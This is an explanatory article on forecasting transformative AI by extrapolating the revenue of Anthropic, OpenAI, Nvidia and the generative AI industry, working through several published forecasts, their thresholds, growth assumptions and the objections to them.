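# Forecasting transformative AI from the growth of AI company revenue

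## What a revenue extrapolation is and how it yields a date

In autumn 2026 Anthropic and OpenAI, the developers of Claude and ChatGPT, were together earning revenue at a rate of roughly $130 billion a year, about a thousandth of the output of the world economy. *An update on AI's most important number*, by You and Bye (2026) of the research group Epoch AI, reports that this combined rate tripled in 2024, more than quadrupled in 2025 and had grown another 3.5 times by August 2026. If it kept tripling every year, it would pass the present output of the United States in about five years. Some forecasters think this kind of extrapolation can help predict when AI will transform the economy.

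In a revenue extrapolation, the forecaster projects a past rate of revenue growth forward to find when revenue would reach a chosen level. This level, called the threshold revenue, is the yearly AI revenue that the forecaster treats as the sign of transformative impact. The calculation fits on one line, but its inputs need more explanation.

### Terms

Run-rate revenue is recent revenue scaled up to a yearly pace. Companies typically multiply the latest month by 12, as the software developer Willison (2026) explains. *Anthropic Says Its Revenue Run Rate Jumped* (Ehsan, 2026) reports that Anthropic instead multiplies the last 28 days of usage fees by 13 and adds monthly subscription fees multiplied by 12, which gave about $81 billion at the end of October 2026. KSL's *OpenAI's September annualized revenue nears $50 billion* puts OpenAI's run rate for September at almost $50 billion. The total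 of about $130 billion is rough because it combines two different months and two sets of accounting rules.

Neither company has earned that much in a year. EconoTimes' *Anthropic Reports $81 Billion Run-Rate Revenue as of Oct. 31, 2026* (2026) puts Anthropic's revenue for the first nine months of 2026 at $33.2 billion. When a company grows this quickly, it earns much more in its latest month than in earlier ones, so its run rate is far above its revenue for the past year. Forecasters use the run rate anyway, because when revenue triples annually, a full-year total is badly out of date by the time the year ends.

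Gross domestic product, or GDP, is the value added in one country in a year. Value added is a firm's sales minus what it buys from other firms. Suppose a farm sells $100 of wheat to a bakery, which turns it into $300 of bread. Sales total $400, but that counts the wheat twice. The farm has added $100 and the bakery $200, so GDP rises by $300. Gross world product is the sum of all countries' GDP, currently somewhat more than $100 trillion.

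Revenue measures sales, while GDP measures value added, so AI revenue is not a share of GDP. If an AI company collects $10 from a customer and spends $6 on rented computers, its own value added is $4. Saying that AI revenue equals a thousandth of the world economy compares their sizes, but does not mean that AI produces a thousandth of the world's output. AI's effect on output could be much larger than its revenue, for instance if a law firm pays $200 for a service that saves it $2,000 of work.

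Transformative AI is AI that changes the economy as much as the industrial revolution did. One measure of this is a roughly tenfold rise in the rate of economic growth. A rise from 3% to 30% a year, for example, would cut the time the economy takes to double from about 23 years to less than three. Economic growth is hard to connect to any company's accounts, so forecasters often use narrower tests. A common one is remote work automation, meaning AI that can do every job people can do from a computer at home.

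### From a growth rate to a date

The simplest version of the method assumes that revenue grows by the same factor every year. This factor is the growth multiple, so a growth multiple of 3× means tripling. After a given number of years, revenue equals current revenue times the growth multiple raised to the power of that number. Setting the result equal to the threshold revenue and solving for the number of years gives:

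years = ln(threshold revenue / current revenue) / ln(growth multiple)

Here ln is the natural logarithm, which turns repeated multiplication into addition. The numerator is the revenue growth still needed, and the denominator is the growth in one year, both measured on a logarithmic scale.

This worked example uses a threshold of $20 trillion a year, which Epoch AI's *The case for multi decade AI timelines* derives by estimating global wages for work that people could do remotely. Workers receive around 60% of US GDP, and jobs that people can do from home account for 46% of US wages, which comes to about $7.4 trillion a year. The US makes up around a quarter of gross world product, so multiplying by four gives roughly $30 trillion. Epoch AI then lowers this to $20 trillion because remote jobs make up a smaller share of wages in most countries than in the US.

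To get from $130 billion to $20 trillion, revenue has to grow about 154-fold. At 3× a year, it would grow 81-fold in four years and 243-fold in five, so the answer is between four and five years. The formula gives ln(154) / ln(3), or 5.04 / 1.10, which is about 4.6 years. Starting from autumn 2026, revenue would reach $20 trillion around the middle of 2031.

On this path, revenue would be about $390 billion in autumn 2027, $1.2 trillion in 2028, $3.5 trillion in 2029 and $10.5 trillion in 2030. Nearly half of the total increase would come in the last seven months.

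Other inputs give other dates. The table shows the number of years from a starting point of $130 billion.

| Threshold revenue | 2× a year | 3× a year | 4× a year |
|---|---|---|---|
| $10 trillion | 6.3 | 4.0 | 3.1 |
| $20 trillion | 7.3 | 4.6 | 3.6 |
| $100 trillion | 9.6 | 6.0 | 4.8 |

Because the formula works on ratios, raising the threshold tenfold delays the crossing by only 2.1 years if revenue triples each year. Errors in the starting figure matter even less. *Anthropic’s growth slowed and costs jumped in the third quarter* (Nolan, 2026) reports that Anthropic had revenue of about $17 billion in the third quarter of 2026, and The Straits Times' *OpenAI Q3 revenue soars nearly 50% to US$10 billion* (2026) reports $10 billion for OpenAI. Multiplying those quarterly figures by four gives a starting point of $108 billion. Using that instead of $130 billion delays the crossing by two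 months. The growth multiple has a much bigger effect, and nobody knows next year's multiple in advance. With the $20 trillion threshold, moving from 3× to 2× a year delays the crossing by more than two and a half years.

### Four choices behind every forecast

Anyone making such a forecast has to choose a revenue series, a threshold and a growth curve, and decide what crossing the threshold would prove. Forecasters do not always state all four choices.

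The choice of revenue series can move the date by years. Anthropic's third-quarter revenue was more than ten times what it had been a year earlier. If its $81 billion run rate kept growing tenfold a year, Anthropic alone would reach $20 trillion in 2.4 years. OpenAI's revenue nearly tripled over the same period, and $50 billion growing at 3× a year would take about 5.5 years to reach $20 trillion. You and Bye prefer to combine the two companies' revenue, because Anthropic was overtaking a larger rival, and that kind of growth can overstate how fast the market is growing. A forecaster could also use the revenue of the whole generative AI market, which an estimate cited by You and Bye puts at nearly $200 billion a year, or the revenue of its suppliers. Epoch AI extrapolates the revenue of the chip designer Nvidia and finds that it would reach $20 trillion in seven to eight years.

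The remote-work wage bill is only one possible threshold. You and Bye use the entire world economy instead. An industry that grows 3× a year grows roughly tenfold every two years, so one that starts at a thousandth of the world economy would need about six years to match the world economy's current size. They call this calculation very naive and do not offer it as a forecast.

Most of the disagreement is about the growth curve. Revenue that grows by a constant multiple forms a straight line on a logarithmic chart, where each step up the axis multiplies the value by the same amount. Companies rarely stay on such a line as they get bigger, and growth showed signs of slowing in 2026. Nolan reports that Anthropic's revenue grew about 47% in the third quarter, after about 144% in the second. Still, growing 47% every quarter for a year would multiply revenue by 4.7. The worked example uses 3×,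 which already allows for a good deal of slowing from that rate.

A threshold based on wages also assumes that AI companies would collect about as much as the workers now earn. Competition might push the price of AI work far below the wages it replaces, so AI could do all remote work while revenue stayed well under $20 trillion. Revenue could also reach the threshold while people still did skilled manual work and much else, if AI companies earned trillions from engineering, law and medical advice.

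Revenue also lags behind what AI can do. You and Bye expect that if models stopped improving tomorrow, revenue would almost certainly keep growing for a while as more customers adopted them. The date when revenue crosses a threshold is therefore closer to a date for economic impact than for the invention of the AI responsible.

### Why forecasters turned to revenue

The main alternative is to extrapolate results on benchmarks, which are standard sets of problems that researchers use to score AI models. Benchmarks are useful for comparing models but have known weaknesses for dating economic change. Developers can train models toward a particular test. Scores also stop being informative once models solve nearly all the problems, and there is no obvious score at which the economy would be transformed.

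Some measures avoid part of this trouble. METR, an organization that evaluates AI models, estimates the length of the tasks a model can complete, measured by how long they would take a skilled person, and this scale has no maximum score. However, the tasks are unusually well defined, and the essay *The tables have turned on AI sceptics* cautions that the results may not carry over to messier real jobs. The same essay treats revenue growth as perhaps the most direct evidence, since under plausible projections AI becomes a large part of the economy in under ten years.

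Revenue is an appealing measure because it comes from buyers, who lose money if the product is useless to them. Sceptics reply that the buying reflects hype, and no doubt some of it does. A business can pay for an AI service for a year before deciding it was not worth the price. But by Ehsan's account, the number of customers paying Anthropic at least $100,000 rose from more than 950 to more than 11,900 in a year. Hype would have to be very widespread and last a long time to explain that growth.

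Revenue is also harder to game than a test score, though companies have some freedom in how they report it. When customers buy access to a model through a cloud platform, OpenAI books only its share of the sale while Anthropic books the full price, as You and Bye note. Revenue can understate how much people use AI when prices fall. According to Nolan, price cuts and discounts reduced Anthropic's revenue growth between the second and third quarters by about $600 million, even as usage rose.

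The last attraction is that revenue is measured in dollars, so forecasters can compare it with GDP. An industry with $20 trillion of revenue is plainly enormous, whereas a benchmark score of 90% has no natural economic equivalent. This makes even a naive projection informative. You and Bye conclude that either the growth of the leading AI companies slows within the next six years, or AI will have dramatically reshaped the economy. That leaves open which will happen, but it makes each further year of tripling useful evidence.

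### The basic objection

To extend a revenue trend, one needs some account of what is causing it and whether the cause will last. One commenter on *The tables have turned on AI sceptics* compares revenue extrapolation to pressing the accelerator of a car. The car speeds up, but anyone who extends the trend indefinitely will predict an impossible speed. The commenter also asks why narrow AI, which is good at some tasks and not others, couldn't make a lot of money. If it can, high revenue is weak evidence that more general AI is close.

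You and Bye suggest two causes for the growth so far: models have improved, and more people have adopted them. Adoption usually follows an S-curve, which starts out nearly exponential, then slows and levels off once most of the likely customers have signed up. Better models can start a new curve. ChatGPT and GPT-4 took OpenAI's revenue from at most tens of millions of dollars a year to an annual pace of $1 billion in 2023, before growth slowed to 3× in 2024. Coding agents, AI systems that carry out programming tasks with little supervision, may have started the 2026 surge in a similar way. They became much more useful around the release of Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.5 in late 2025. If that is right, the apparently straight line is made up of successive S-curves, and it will stay straight only if new ones keep starting in time.

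Past data cannot settle whether AI revenue will grow to rival gross world product. No company's revenue ever has, so a forecaster who looked only at other companies would conclude that AI revenue never will, while one who looked only at AI revenue since 2023 would expect it to do so in the early 2030s. Choosing between these forecasts requires judging what future AI systems will be able to do, which many people hoped to avoid by extrapolating revenue.

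## The main published forecasts, step by step

Five published extrapolations give dates between the end of 2026 and 2033. They start from different revenue series, assume growth of 2× to 10× a year, and use thresholds from $100 billion to about $100 trillion. The arithmetic in all five is correct to within a few months. However, none of the forecasters takes the resulting date at face value, and several have since changed their forecasts for reasons that have little to do with revenue.

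### Remote work and a fifth of US GDP

Ege Erdil, then a researcher at Epoch AI, published the first of the five forecasts in April 2025. It extrapolates Nvidia's revenue and reaches the $20 trillion remote-work threshold in seven to eight years. Erdil chose Nvidia because it files quarterly accounts and sells to large technology companies as well as to AI labs.

Erdil's article gives enough information for a rough estimate of its starting figure and growth multiple, though it states neither. Nvidia's annualized revenue had risen by about $20 billion every quarter since early 2023, or $160 billion over eight quarters. Growing from $160 billion to $20 trillion takes a 125-fold increase, or about seven doublings, so revenue has to roughly double each year to get there in seven or eight years.

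The same figures also support a much slower forecast. If Nvidia kept adding $80 billion a year ($20 billion a quarter), it would need about 250 years to reach $20 trillion. Erdil considers this far too pessimistic but expects growth to slow. Internet companies' revenue doubled every year on average in the 1990s, then its growth rate fell by a factor of ten after the dotcom boom. Erdil prefers a path between the two extremes, in which the growth rate falls by about 30% each time revenue doubles. This gives about a 30% chance that remote work will be automated within 10 years, with a median of about 20 years.

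Erdil supports the 20-year figure with a second calculation, based on computing power. If chips keep getting cheaper at the present rate, a dollar will buy about 3 × 10²⁰ operations in 20 years. At that price, $10 trillion a year would buy 3 × 10³³ operations a year, or roughly 10²⁶ per second. Erdil assumes that a human brain performs about 10¹⁵ operations per second, which is a rough guess. On that assumption, eight billion brains perform 8 × 10²⁴, about a twelfth of the AI total. This estimate isn't fully independent of revenue, because someone would have to pay the $10 trillion a year.

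Ryan Greenblatt of Redwood Research, an AI safety research group, replied to Erdil with a version based on GDP. Greenblatt started with AI company revenue of about $20 billion for 2025 and assigned half to the US. The target was a fifth of US GDP, or about $6 trillion. Greenblatt assumed a value multiplier of 10, meaning that AI raises GDP by ten times what AI companies collect, because customers keep most of the benefit, so $600 billion of US revenue would be enough to reach the target.

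Revenue had been growing about 3× a year. At that rate, the 60-fold increase from $10 billion to $600 billion takes ln(60) / ln(3) = 3.7 years. Starting from the middle of 2025, revenue would reach $600 billion in early 2029, which agrees with Greenblatt's answer of early or middle 2029. Revenue would triple in the last year before then, so two thirds of the effect on GDP would arrive in that year. This would add about 13% to GDP, slightly more than the growth of about 10% that Greenblatt mentions.

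The value multiplier is uncertain, and Greenblatt also considers 3 and 5. A multiplier of 5 doubles the threshold to $1.2 trillion and delays the crossing by about eight months. A multiplier of 3 raises the threshold to $2 trillion and delays the crossing by 13 months. Greenblatt gave about a 35% chance that revenue would keep growing at least exponentially and pass $600 billion before 2030.

So far revenue has exceeded this projection. Tripling every year from $20 billion in mid-2025 would have brought worldwide revenue to a little over $80 billion by autumn 2026, but Anthropic and OpenAI alone had reached about $130 billion by then. If half of that comes from the US, the same calculation now gives a date of autumn 2028.

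### The size of the world economy

The AI Futures Project, the group behind the scenario AI 2027, includes a short revenue extrapolation in its *AI Futures Model* (2025). The extrapolation uses a much higher threshold, the point at which AI revenue would make up most of the world economy. It starts from $20 billion at the end of 2025, assumes growth of 4.1× a year, and reaches $100 trillion around the end of 2031.

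This requires a 5,000-fold increase, which takes ln(5,000) / ln(4.1) = 6.0 years if revenue grows 4.1-fold each year, so the date is calculated correctly. Revenue would pass half of the world economy about six months earlier. The starting figure was probably too low, since You and Bye later put the revenue of the two leading companies at $30 billion at the beginning of 2026. Correcting it makes the date only about three months earlier.

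You and Bye get their six-year figure by starting from a combined run rate of $105 billion in August 2026 and treating two years of tripling as a tenfold increase. The increase is actually ninefold, so the exact answer is 6.2 years, or late 2032. With the AI Futures Project's annual growth rate of 4.1×, their date would be mid-2031.

### Anthropic's revenue and AGI

In 2026 the AI forecaster Thomas Larsen used AI company revenue to forecast when artificial general intelligence (AGI) will arrive. The term usually means AI that can do almost everything people can do. Larsen suggests a narrower test, which AI would pass once AI research would slow down more from losing its AIs than from losing its people.

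Larsen starts from Anthropic's revenue, which had grown 10× a year for three years and reached $10 billion at the end of 2025. Larsen supposes that the leading AI company will have annual revenue of between $100 billion and $10 trillion when AGI arrives. If Anthropic keeps growing 10× a year, it will reach the bottom of that range at the end of 2026 and the top at the end of 2028, so AGI would arrive between those dates.

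The calculation is simple, but the range needs justification. Larsen rules out a figure below $100 billion because AGI in 2026 seems unlikely, but the argument is supposed to estimate when AGI will arrive. For the top of the range, Larsen reasons that if one company earned a tenth of gross world product, the whole AI industry would probably earn at least half. Anthropic had about a third of generative AI revenue in summer 2026. If it kept that share, $10 trillion for Anthropic would mean about $30 trillion for the industry, which is less than 30% of gross world product and well below Larsen's estimate of at least half.

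The growth assumption has been accurate so far. TMTPost's *Anthropic：截至今年10月底，年化营收约为810亿美元* (2026) reports that Anthropic's run rate was about $81 billion at the end of October 2026, $10 billion more than a month earlier. Adding another $10 billion in each of the next two months would take it just past $100 billion by the end of the year, almost exactly on Larsen's trend line.

But much of that growth came early in the year, when Anthropic more than tripled its run rate in a single quarter. In October, the run rate grew about 14%. Twelve months of growth at that rate would multiply revenue by 4.9, around half of what Larsen's assumption requires. Anthropic would then go from $100 billion to $10 trillion in 2.9 years, near the end of 2029. As Ehsan notes, Anthropic warns in its own filing that growth may slow sharply.

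### The five forecasts compared

The table gives the inputs to each forecast. Erdil's starting figure and growth multiple are the approximate values worked out above.

| Forecast | Revenue series | Start | Growth per year | Threshold revenue | Date if growth never slows | Author's own confidence |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Erdil, April 2025 | Nvidia | $160 billion | 2× | $20 trillion | 2032 to 2033 | About 30% within 10 years; median about 20 years |
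| Greenblatt, 2025 | AI companies, US only | $10 billion | 3× | $600 billion | Early to middle 2029 | About 35% before 2030 |
| AI Futures Project, December 2025 | Frontier AI companies | $20 billion | 4.1× | $100 trillion | End of 2031 | Gives it some weight, but trusts other methods more |
| Larsen, 2026 | Anthropic | $10 billion | 10× | $100 billion to $10 trillion | End of 2026 to end of 2028 | No probability; expects growth to slow |
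| You and Bye, August 2026 | Anthropic and OpenAI | $105 billion | 3× | About $100 trillion | Late 2032 | Not a reasonable forecast |

Much of the spread comes from the choice of threshold. If every forecaster had started in autumn 2026 with the latest AI company revenue and assumed that it tripled each year, their thresholds would still be reached up to four years apart. Revenue would reach Greenblatt's threshold in autumn 2028, the top of Larsen's range in early 2031, Erdil's threshold in mid-2031 and the size of the world economy in autumn 2032.

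### Why the forecasters reject their own dates

The main reason is that they expect growth to slow. Larsen calls continued 10× growth dubious, but says it could conceivably last until AGI. The AI Futures Project sees "something silly" in the exercise, because every earlier technology sector that grew this fast eventually leveled off. You and Bye would normally expect growth to fall as companies mature, from 3× a year to 2×, then to 50%, and finally to the 20% or 30% typical of today's technology giants.

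Greenblatt is less sure that this pattern applies. Greenblatt thinks AI revenue has risen mostly because the technology keeps improving, and sees no particular reason for that to stop. Growth could still slow if investment ran out, chip factories reached their limits (perhaps around 2029), or only a few industries wanted much AI. It could also speed up if AI systems helped businesses adopt AI.

Greenblatt expected faster progress than Erdil. Greenblatt gave a 35% chance that AI would reach a fifth of US GDP before 2030, and projected that it would automate remote work at about the same time. Erdil gave a 30% chance that remote work would be automated by 2035. Greenblatt extrapolated the revenue of AI companies, which was tripling each year, while Erdil used Nvidia's, which was roughly doubling. Erdil also saw more reason to expect growth to slow.

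Another reason for the AI Futures Project's caution is that nobody knows how much revenue would correspond to AGI. The group prefers to extrapolate what AI systems can do and uses revenue as a secondary check. Daniel Kokotajlo, one of its forecasters, still gives some weight to the answer of "early 2030s".

You and Bye are more confident about the near term. If the two companies' combined revenue passes $300 billion a year by August 2027 and AI keeps doing better on benchmarks until then, they expect AI to become a trillion-dollar industry eventually, even if models stop improving then. Revenue would have to keep tripling for one more year to meet that condition, compared with six years to match the size of the world economy.

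### How the forecasts have changed

Erdil's median has moved earlier. In spring 2025, it was 20 years away, or about 2045, for the automation of remote work. Erdil said in an interview on the Dwarkesh Podcast that year that this meant AI doing "literally everything" people can do remotely. Patel (2026), in *AI researchers debate what we should do next*, gives Erdil's median for full automation as 2040. That is a shift of five years if "full automation" refers to remote work alone, and a larger change if it also includes physical work.

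In a November 2026 debate hosted by Patel, Erdil and Kokotajlo mainly disagreed about the likelihood of a software-only singularity, a feedback loop in which AI systems improve their own software and so speed up AI research enormously without any increase in computing power. In 2025 Erdil gave about a 10% chance of a temporary tenfold acceleration of this kind within a decade. By the time of the debate, he gave a 10% to 20% chance of a software-only singularity within three years, while Kokotajlo thought it more than 50% likely. If such a loop began, AI could become far more capable well before revenue caught up, and extrapolating revenue would give too late a date for transformative AI.

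Greenblatt has moved a forecast both later and earlier, though for a different milestone, the full automation of AI research and development. In Redwood Research's *My AGI timeline updates from GPT-5 (and 2025 so far)* (2025), Greenblatt judged full automation in under three years about half as likely as before. In Redwood Research's *AIs can now often do massive easy-to-verify SWE tasks* (April 2026), Greenblatt raised the probability of reaching it by the end of 2028 from about 15% to a little below 30%, because of AI's performance on very large software engineering ("SWE") tasks that are easy to check. Greenblatt also warned that these guesses were unstable.

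In 2026 the AI Futures Project also moved its forecasts to earlier dates, mostly because of progress in coding. It forecasts when an "Automated Coder" will arrive, meaning an AI so useful that a leading AI company would rather lay off all its human software engineers than stop using it to write code. The project's *Q1 2026 Timelines Update* (2026) moved Kokotajlo's median from late 2029 to mid-2028 and his colleague Eli Lifland's from early 2032 to mid-2030. The group relied mainly on METR's measurements of the length of tasks AI can complete. As supporting evidence, it cited the revenue of Anthropic's coding product Claude Code, which had reached an annual pace of $2.5 billion nine months after its release.

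Kokotajlo had said in advance that revenue growth of 4× or more in 2026 would be evidence for shorter timelines, and that growth of 2× or less would be evidence for longer ones. Growth from $30 billion at the start of the year to about $130 billion in autumn is already 4.3×.

A commenter on the *Q1 2026 Timelines Update* extended both companies' revenue trends and got $100 billion for Anthropic and $60 billion for OpenAI. The commenter found this hard to believe because Anthropic had less computing power than OpenAI. To earn so much more, it would have to divert computing power from research or have much higher margins. But by October, Anthropic's run rate was about $81 billion and OpenAI's was about $50 billion, so the projection looked quite good.

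In a later update, the AI Futures Project made revenue one of three methods for estimating when the Automated Coder will arrive. This version predicts revenue from AI capability rather than from time. The leading AI company's revenue has grown about tenfold for every 15-point rise on the Epoch Capabilities Index, which combines scores from many benchmarks. The index currently rises about 15 points a year, so this relationship gives growth of about 10× a year, which matches Anthropic's. If AI progress slows, predicted revenue growth slows too. The group expects Anthropic's growth to fall soon and uses 5× to 7× a year as the current rate.

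The other two methods use METR's task lengths and the speedup AI gives to programmers, and all three produced similar dates. The group finds this agreement somewhat encouraging, but its forecasters had to guess parts of each calculation, such as how much revenue the leading company would have when the Automated Coder arrived. They acknowledge they may have unconsciously chosen values that confirmed what they already believed.

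### The circularity objection

One reply to Larsen was a parallel argument about a puppy that has doubled in size over the past few weeks. If the puppy keeps growing at that rate, it will become bigger than Clifford, the giant red dog of the children's books. Only a mutant super-puppy could grow that big, so by this reasoning the puppy must be one.

The reasoning is valid if the trend continues, but only someone who already believes in the mutation should expect the trend to continue. Larsen's critic sees the same problem in the argument about AGI. If Anthropic can earn $10 trillion only by building AGI, someone who thinks AGI is 20 years away will think $10 trillion is also about 20 years away. Telling that person that revenue will reach $10 trillion in 2028 assumes what they dispute.

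A commenter on *The tables have turned on AI sceptics* makes the same point with Jersey Mike's Subs, an American sandwich chain whose revenue grew from $2.68 billion in 2022 to $4.2 billion in 2025. The commenter calculates that at this rate its revenue would exceed US GDP within 30 years, and jokes that only inventing AGI could explain such growth. The calculation is wrong by a factor of about 100. At that rate, the chain's revenue would be about $375 billion after 30 years and would take roughly 60 years to match US GDP.

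The joke still works despite the mistake, but the mistake hides an important difference. The sandwich trend would have to last about 20 times as long as the three years of data behind it, while Larsen's would only have to continue for as long as it already has. Growth of 10× a year is still hard for a company to sustain for that long, but this is a much smaller extrapolation.

There is also better reason to expect a puppy to stop growing, because all previous puppies have stopped and we know roughly how large dogs get. AI has no such known limit, since it could in principle learn to do all the work that people now do. The commenter's opponent in the sandwich exchange adds that AI revenue rises as AI becomes more useful, so higher revenue is a sign of more general ability. A sandwich chain that grew as fast as Anthropic would also be a sign of drastic economic change, but not of AGI.

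The objection correctly rules out counting future revenue as evidence. Nobody has observed Anthropic earning $10 trillion, and a forecast that it will is only as good as the reasons for expecting AI to keep improving. Revenue it has already earned is evidence, though. People who expected AI to level off soon would not have predicted an $81 billion run rate in October 2026, so the figure should move them somewhat toward Larsen's view, whatever they think about 2028.

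Another reply is to drop the word AGI. Larsen's argument then becomes that, at its current rate of growth, Anthropic's AI will take over large parts of the economy within a few years. The critic who told the puppy story accepted this version, which still depends on growth continuing but no longer uses revenue to prove that a particular kind of AI exists.

Revenue of $10 trillion a year would be much stronger evidence of AGI in 2029 than in 2036. AI only slightly better than today's might generate that much after spreading through the economy for a decade. It could hardly do so by 2029, because businesses would not have had time to build the products and reorganize around them.

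The sandwich commenter offered to bet that Anthropic's run rate would not reach $125 billion by the end of 2026. Reaching it would now take growth of more than 50% in two months. The commenter also offered to bet that the run rate would still be below $200 billion on June 1, 2027. If it kept growing at October's monthly rate, it would be about $204 billion on that day.

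## Which revenue figures to extrapolate

Forecasters can extrapolate the revenue of a single AI lab, of Anthropic and OpenAI combined, of the whole generative AI industry, or of Nvidia. In autumn 2026 these figures ranged from about $50 billion a year for OpenAI to more than $460 billion for Nvidia. The difference in growth matters more than this ninefold gap. Over the past year Nvidia's quarterly revenue doubled, while Anthropic's grew twelvefold.

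Most thresholds describe what customers would pay for work done by AI, so the ideal series would count every dollar that final customers spend on AI exactly once. The industry-wide estimate comes closest, but it relies heavily on modeling. The other series are easier to observe but measure something slightly different.

### A single lab

Anthropic has published the most detailed accounts, because it sold shares to the public in November 2026. Its revenue was $16.956 billion in the third quarter of 2026, up from $11.555 billion in the second quarter and $1.382 billion a year earlier, according to *Anthropic swings to $567m Q3 operating loss on $5bn of short-term compute* (Rijo, 2026). Revenue grew similarly in earlier years, from $41 million in 2023 to $386 million in 2024 and $4.6 billion in 2025, according to *AI firm Anthropic files for Nasdaq IPO, reports $16.3 billion half-year revenue*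 (IANS, 2026).

OpenAI is still privately held, so its revenue figures mostly come from leaks. The Information's *OpenAI Revenue Jumps to $10 Billion in Third Quarter* cites a person familiar with what the company told investors. Forlini (2026), in *OpenAI’s revenue growth rate is reportedly stagnating after GPT-6.2’s disappointing debut*, reports that OpenAI's run rate was roughly $50 billion at the end of November. That was about the same as two months earlier and 20% below what the company expected, partly because its latest model was unpopular. OpenAI declined to explain how it calculates the figure.

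A lab's revenue covers what consumers, businesses and app developers pay for its models, but it excludes much of the value that other companies get from AI. Epoch AI leaves out two large items when it estimates lab revenue. One is the benefit to Google of using its own models in its search engine, which could be much larger than what its AI lab earns from outside customers. The other is what companies earn by reselling a lab's models. Microsoft sells access to OpenAI's models through its own products, and Microsoft's AI revenue had reportedly reached an annual rate of $13 billion by January 2025.

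A lab can grow by taking customers from a rival, which is a bigger problem for extrapolation. Suppose customers spend $10 billion on AI one year and $30 billion the next. If a small lab's share rises from 10% to 50%, its revenue goes from $1 billion to $15 billion. Someone extrapolating from that lab alone would assume growth of 15× a year, although the market grew only 3×.

Something like this happened to Anthropic. Its run rate rose 81-fold between the start of 2025 and the end of October 2026, from about $1 billion to $81 billion. Over the same period, the combined run rate of Anthropic and OpenAI grew only 20-fold. The remaining factor of four came from Anthropic's share of the total, which rose from about 15% to 62%. Anthropic can't repeat that gain, because even taking all of OpenAI's revenue would multiply its own by only 1.6.

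Customers move between Anthropic and OpenAI. Sacra's *Anthropic* describes companies that use both labs and shift work to whichever has the better model for a task. It also cites a report that Spellbook, a maker of contract-review software, moved much of its spending to OpenAI after Anthropic launched a competing legal product. However, OpenAI's revenue nearly tripled in the year to the third quarter of 2026, so Anthropic was mostly winning a larger share of a growing market.

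### Gross and net booking

Labs also sell their models through cloud platforms, but they differ in how they record these sales. Suppose a customer pays a cloud company $100 to use a model, and the cloud company keeps $30. Under gross booking, the lab records revenue of $100 and treats the $30 as a cost. Under net booking, it records only the $70 it receives. Anthropic books these sales gross and OpenAI books them net.

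OpenAI's run rate in autumn 2026 was about $50 billion counted net and about $70 billion counted gross. The choice affects how OpenAI compares with Anthropic, whose $81 billion is 62% more than OpenAI's net figure but only 16% more than OpenAI's gross figure.

The choice has little effect on the date. The larger figure is 1.4 times the smaller one, and at 3× growth, revenue rises 1.4-fold in:

ln(1.4) / ln(3) = 0.31 years

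That is just under four months. The effect on the combined series is smaller because Anthropic's half is already counted gross. Counting both labs gross raises the total from about $130 billion to $150 billion and brings the date forward by less than two months.

Gross booking better matches a threshold based on wages because it counts everything the customer pays. Net booking can also distort growth. If OpenAI's customers switched from buying directly to buying through cloud companies, its reported revenue would fall even though they spent just as much on AI.

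### Anthropic and OpenAI combined

Adding the two labs' revenue together removes the effect of customers moving between them. The table shows the combined run rate that You and Bye report up to August 2026, plus the autumn total. The last column gives the annualized growth rate since the previous row.

| Date | Combined run rate | Growth pace per year |
|---|---|---|
| Start of 2024 | $2.1 billion | |
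| Start of 2025 | $6.5 billion | 3.1× |
| Start of 2026 | $30 billion | 4.7× |
| August 2026 | $105 billion | 7.5× |
| End of October 2026 | About $130 billion | About 2.4× |

OpenAI earned almost all of this revenue in 2023. Its run rate was about $210 million at the start of the year, while Anthropic's was only about $100 million in October.

The 7.5× pace for 2026 includes some slowing. You and Bye put the combined run rate at about $55 billion at the end of March, so it nearly doubled in three months and then took about four months to double again. They warn against taking these calculations literally, because the dates and amounts are uncertain. Still, the drop to 2.4× is too large for rounding to explain.

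The combined series omits Google, Microsoft's resale business and what app developers earn beyond the fees they pay to labs. It omits little revenue from smaller labs, since every other company devoted to developing models had a run rate below $1 billion in late 2025 or 2026, according to You and Bye.

### The whole generative AI industry

An estimate of the whole industry's revenue must count each dollar only once. Business Engineer's *The Shape of The AI Economy* explains how the research group Exponential View does this. When a customer pays $100 for Cursor, a coding tool, about $60 goes to Anthropic or OpenAI to use their models. The lab then spends about $30 of that on cloud computing. Adding up all three companies' revenue gives $190, although the customer spent only $100. Exponential View instead assigns $40 to the app, $30 to the lab and $30 to the cloud company.

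Using this method, Exponential View estimated that the industry's revenue was running at about $175 billion a year in June 2026. CFA UK's *The State of the AI Economy* reports that revenue had grown about 35% a quarter for more than a year, which works out to 3.3× a year. At that rate, it would reach $20 trillion a year in mid-2030.

Business Engineer describes $110 billion as revenue over the latest 12 months and $175 billion as the current yearly pace. CFA UK's summary gives the same figures as revenue for 2025 and 2026, which would imply growth of only 1.6×. Business Engineer's description fits growth of 35% a quarter much better. A forecaster who mistook the two figures for consecutive years would get a date of about 2036 instead of 2030.

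The industry estimate also suggests that Anthropic and OpenAI grew faster than other AI sellers. At 35% growth a quarter, the industry's run rate would have been around $100 billion at the start of 2026, when the two labs' combined run rate was $30 billion. By August the labs had reached $105 billion and the industry was approaching $200 billion, so the labs' share had risen from less than a third to more than half. Even the combined series may therefore overstate how fast the market is growing.

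The main weakness of the industry series is that outsiders can't easily check it. Exponential View had to build accounts for each major company, including many that publish little. Simpler totals avoid this work but count some money twice. For example, MediaPost's *Anthropic, OpenAI Hold Majority Of Startup AI Revenue* reports combined revenue of nearly $80 billion a year for 34 startups, including both Cursor and the labs that Cursor pays.

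Broader definitions produce very different totals. Dubach's *Reconciling Enterprise AI Revenue* compares estimates for 2025 that run from $37 billion for US businesses' spending on generative AI to $1.478 trillion for all AI spending worldwide. A forecast needs to take its starting figure and its growth rate from the same series, so it should not apply the labs' growth rate to the $1.478 trillion, which measures something other than their revenue. At 3× growth, the fortyfold gap between the two estimates would move the forecast date by more than three years.

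### Nvidia

Nvidia has published accounts for much longer than the labs, and its revenue is larger. It reported $115.8 billion for the quarter ending October 25, 2026, up 20% from the previous quarter and 103% from a year earlier. Multiplying by four gives about $463 billion a year. About 93% of the quarter's revenue came from data centers. secwatch.observer's *Nvidia Q3 FY27 revenue $115.8B, up 103% YoY* (2026) reports that the largest cloud companies accounted for $60.1 billion of the data center revenue, while sales to smaller AI clouds and other businesses nearly tripled to $47.5 billion.

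So far, the $463 billion figure fits Erdil's 2025 extrapolation. Doubling every year from $160 billion in spring 2025 gives about $450 billion by autumn 2026, whereas adding $80 billion a year gives only $280 billion. If revenue kept doubling every year from $463 billion, it would reach $20 trillion in early 2032.

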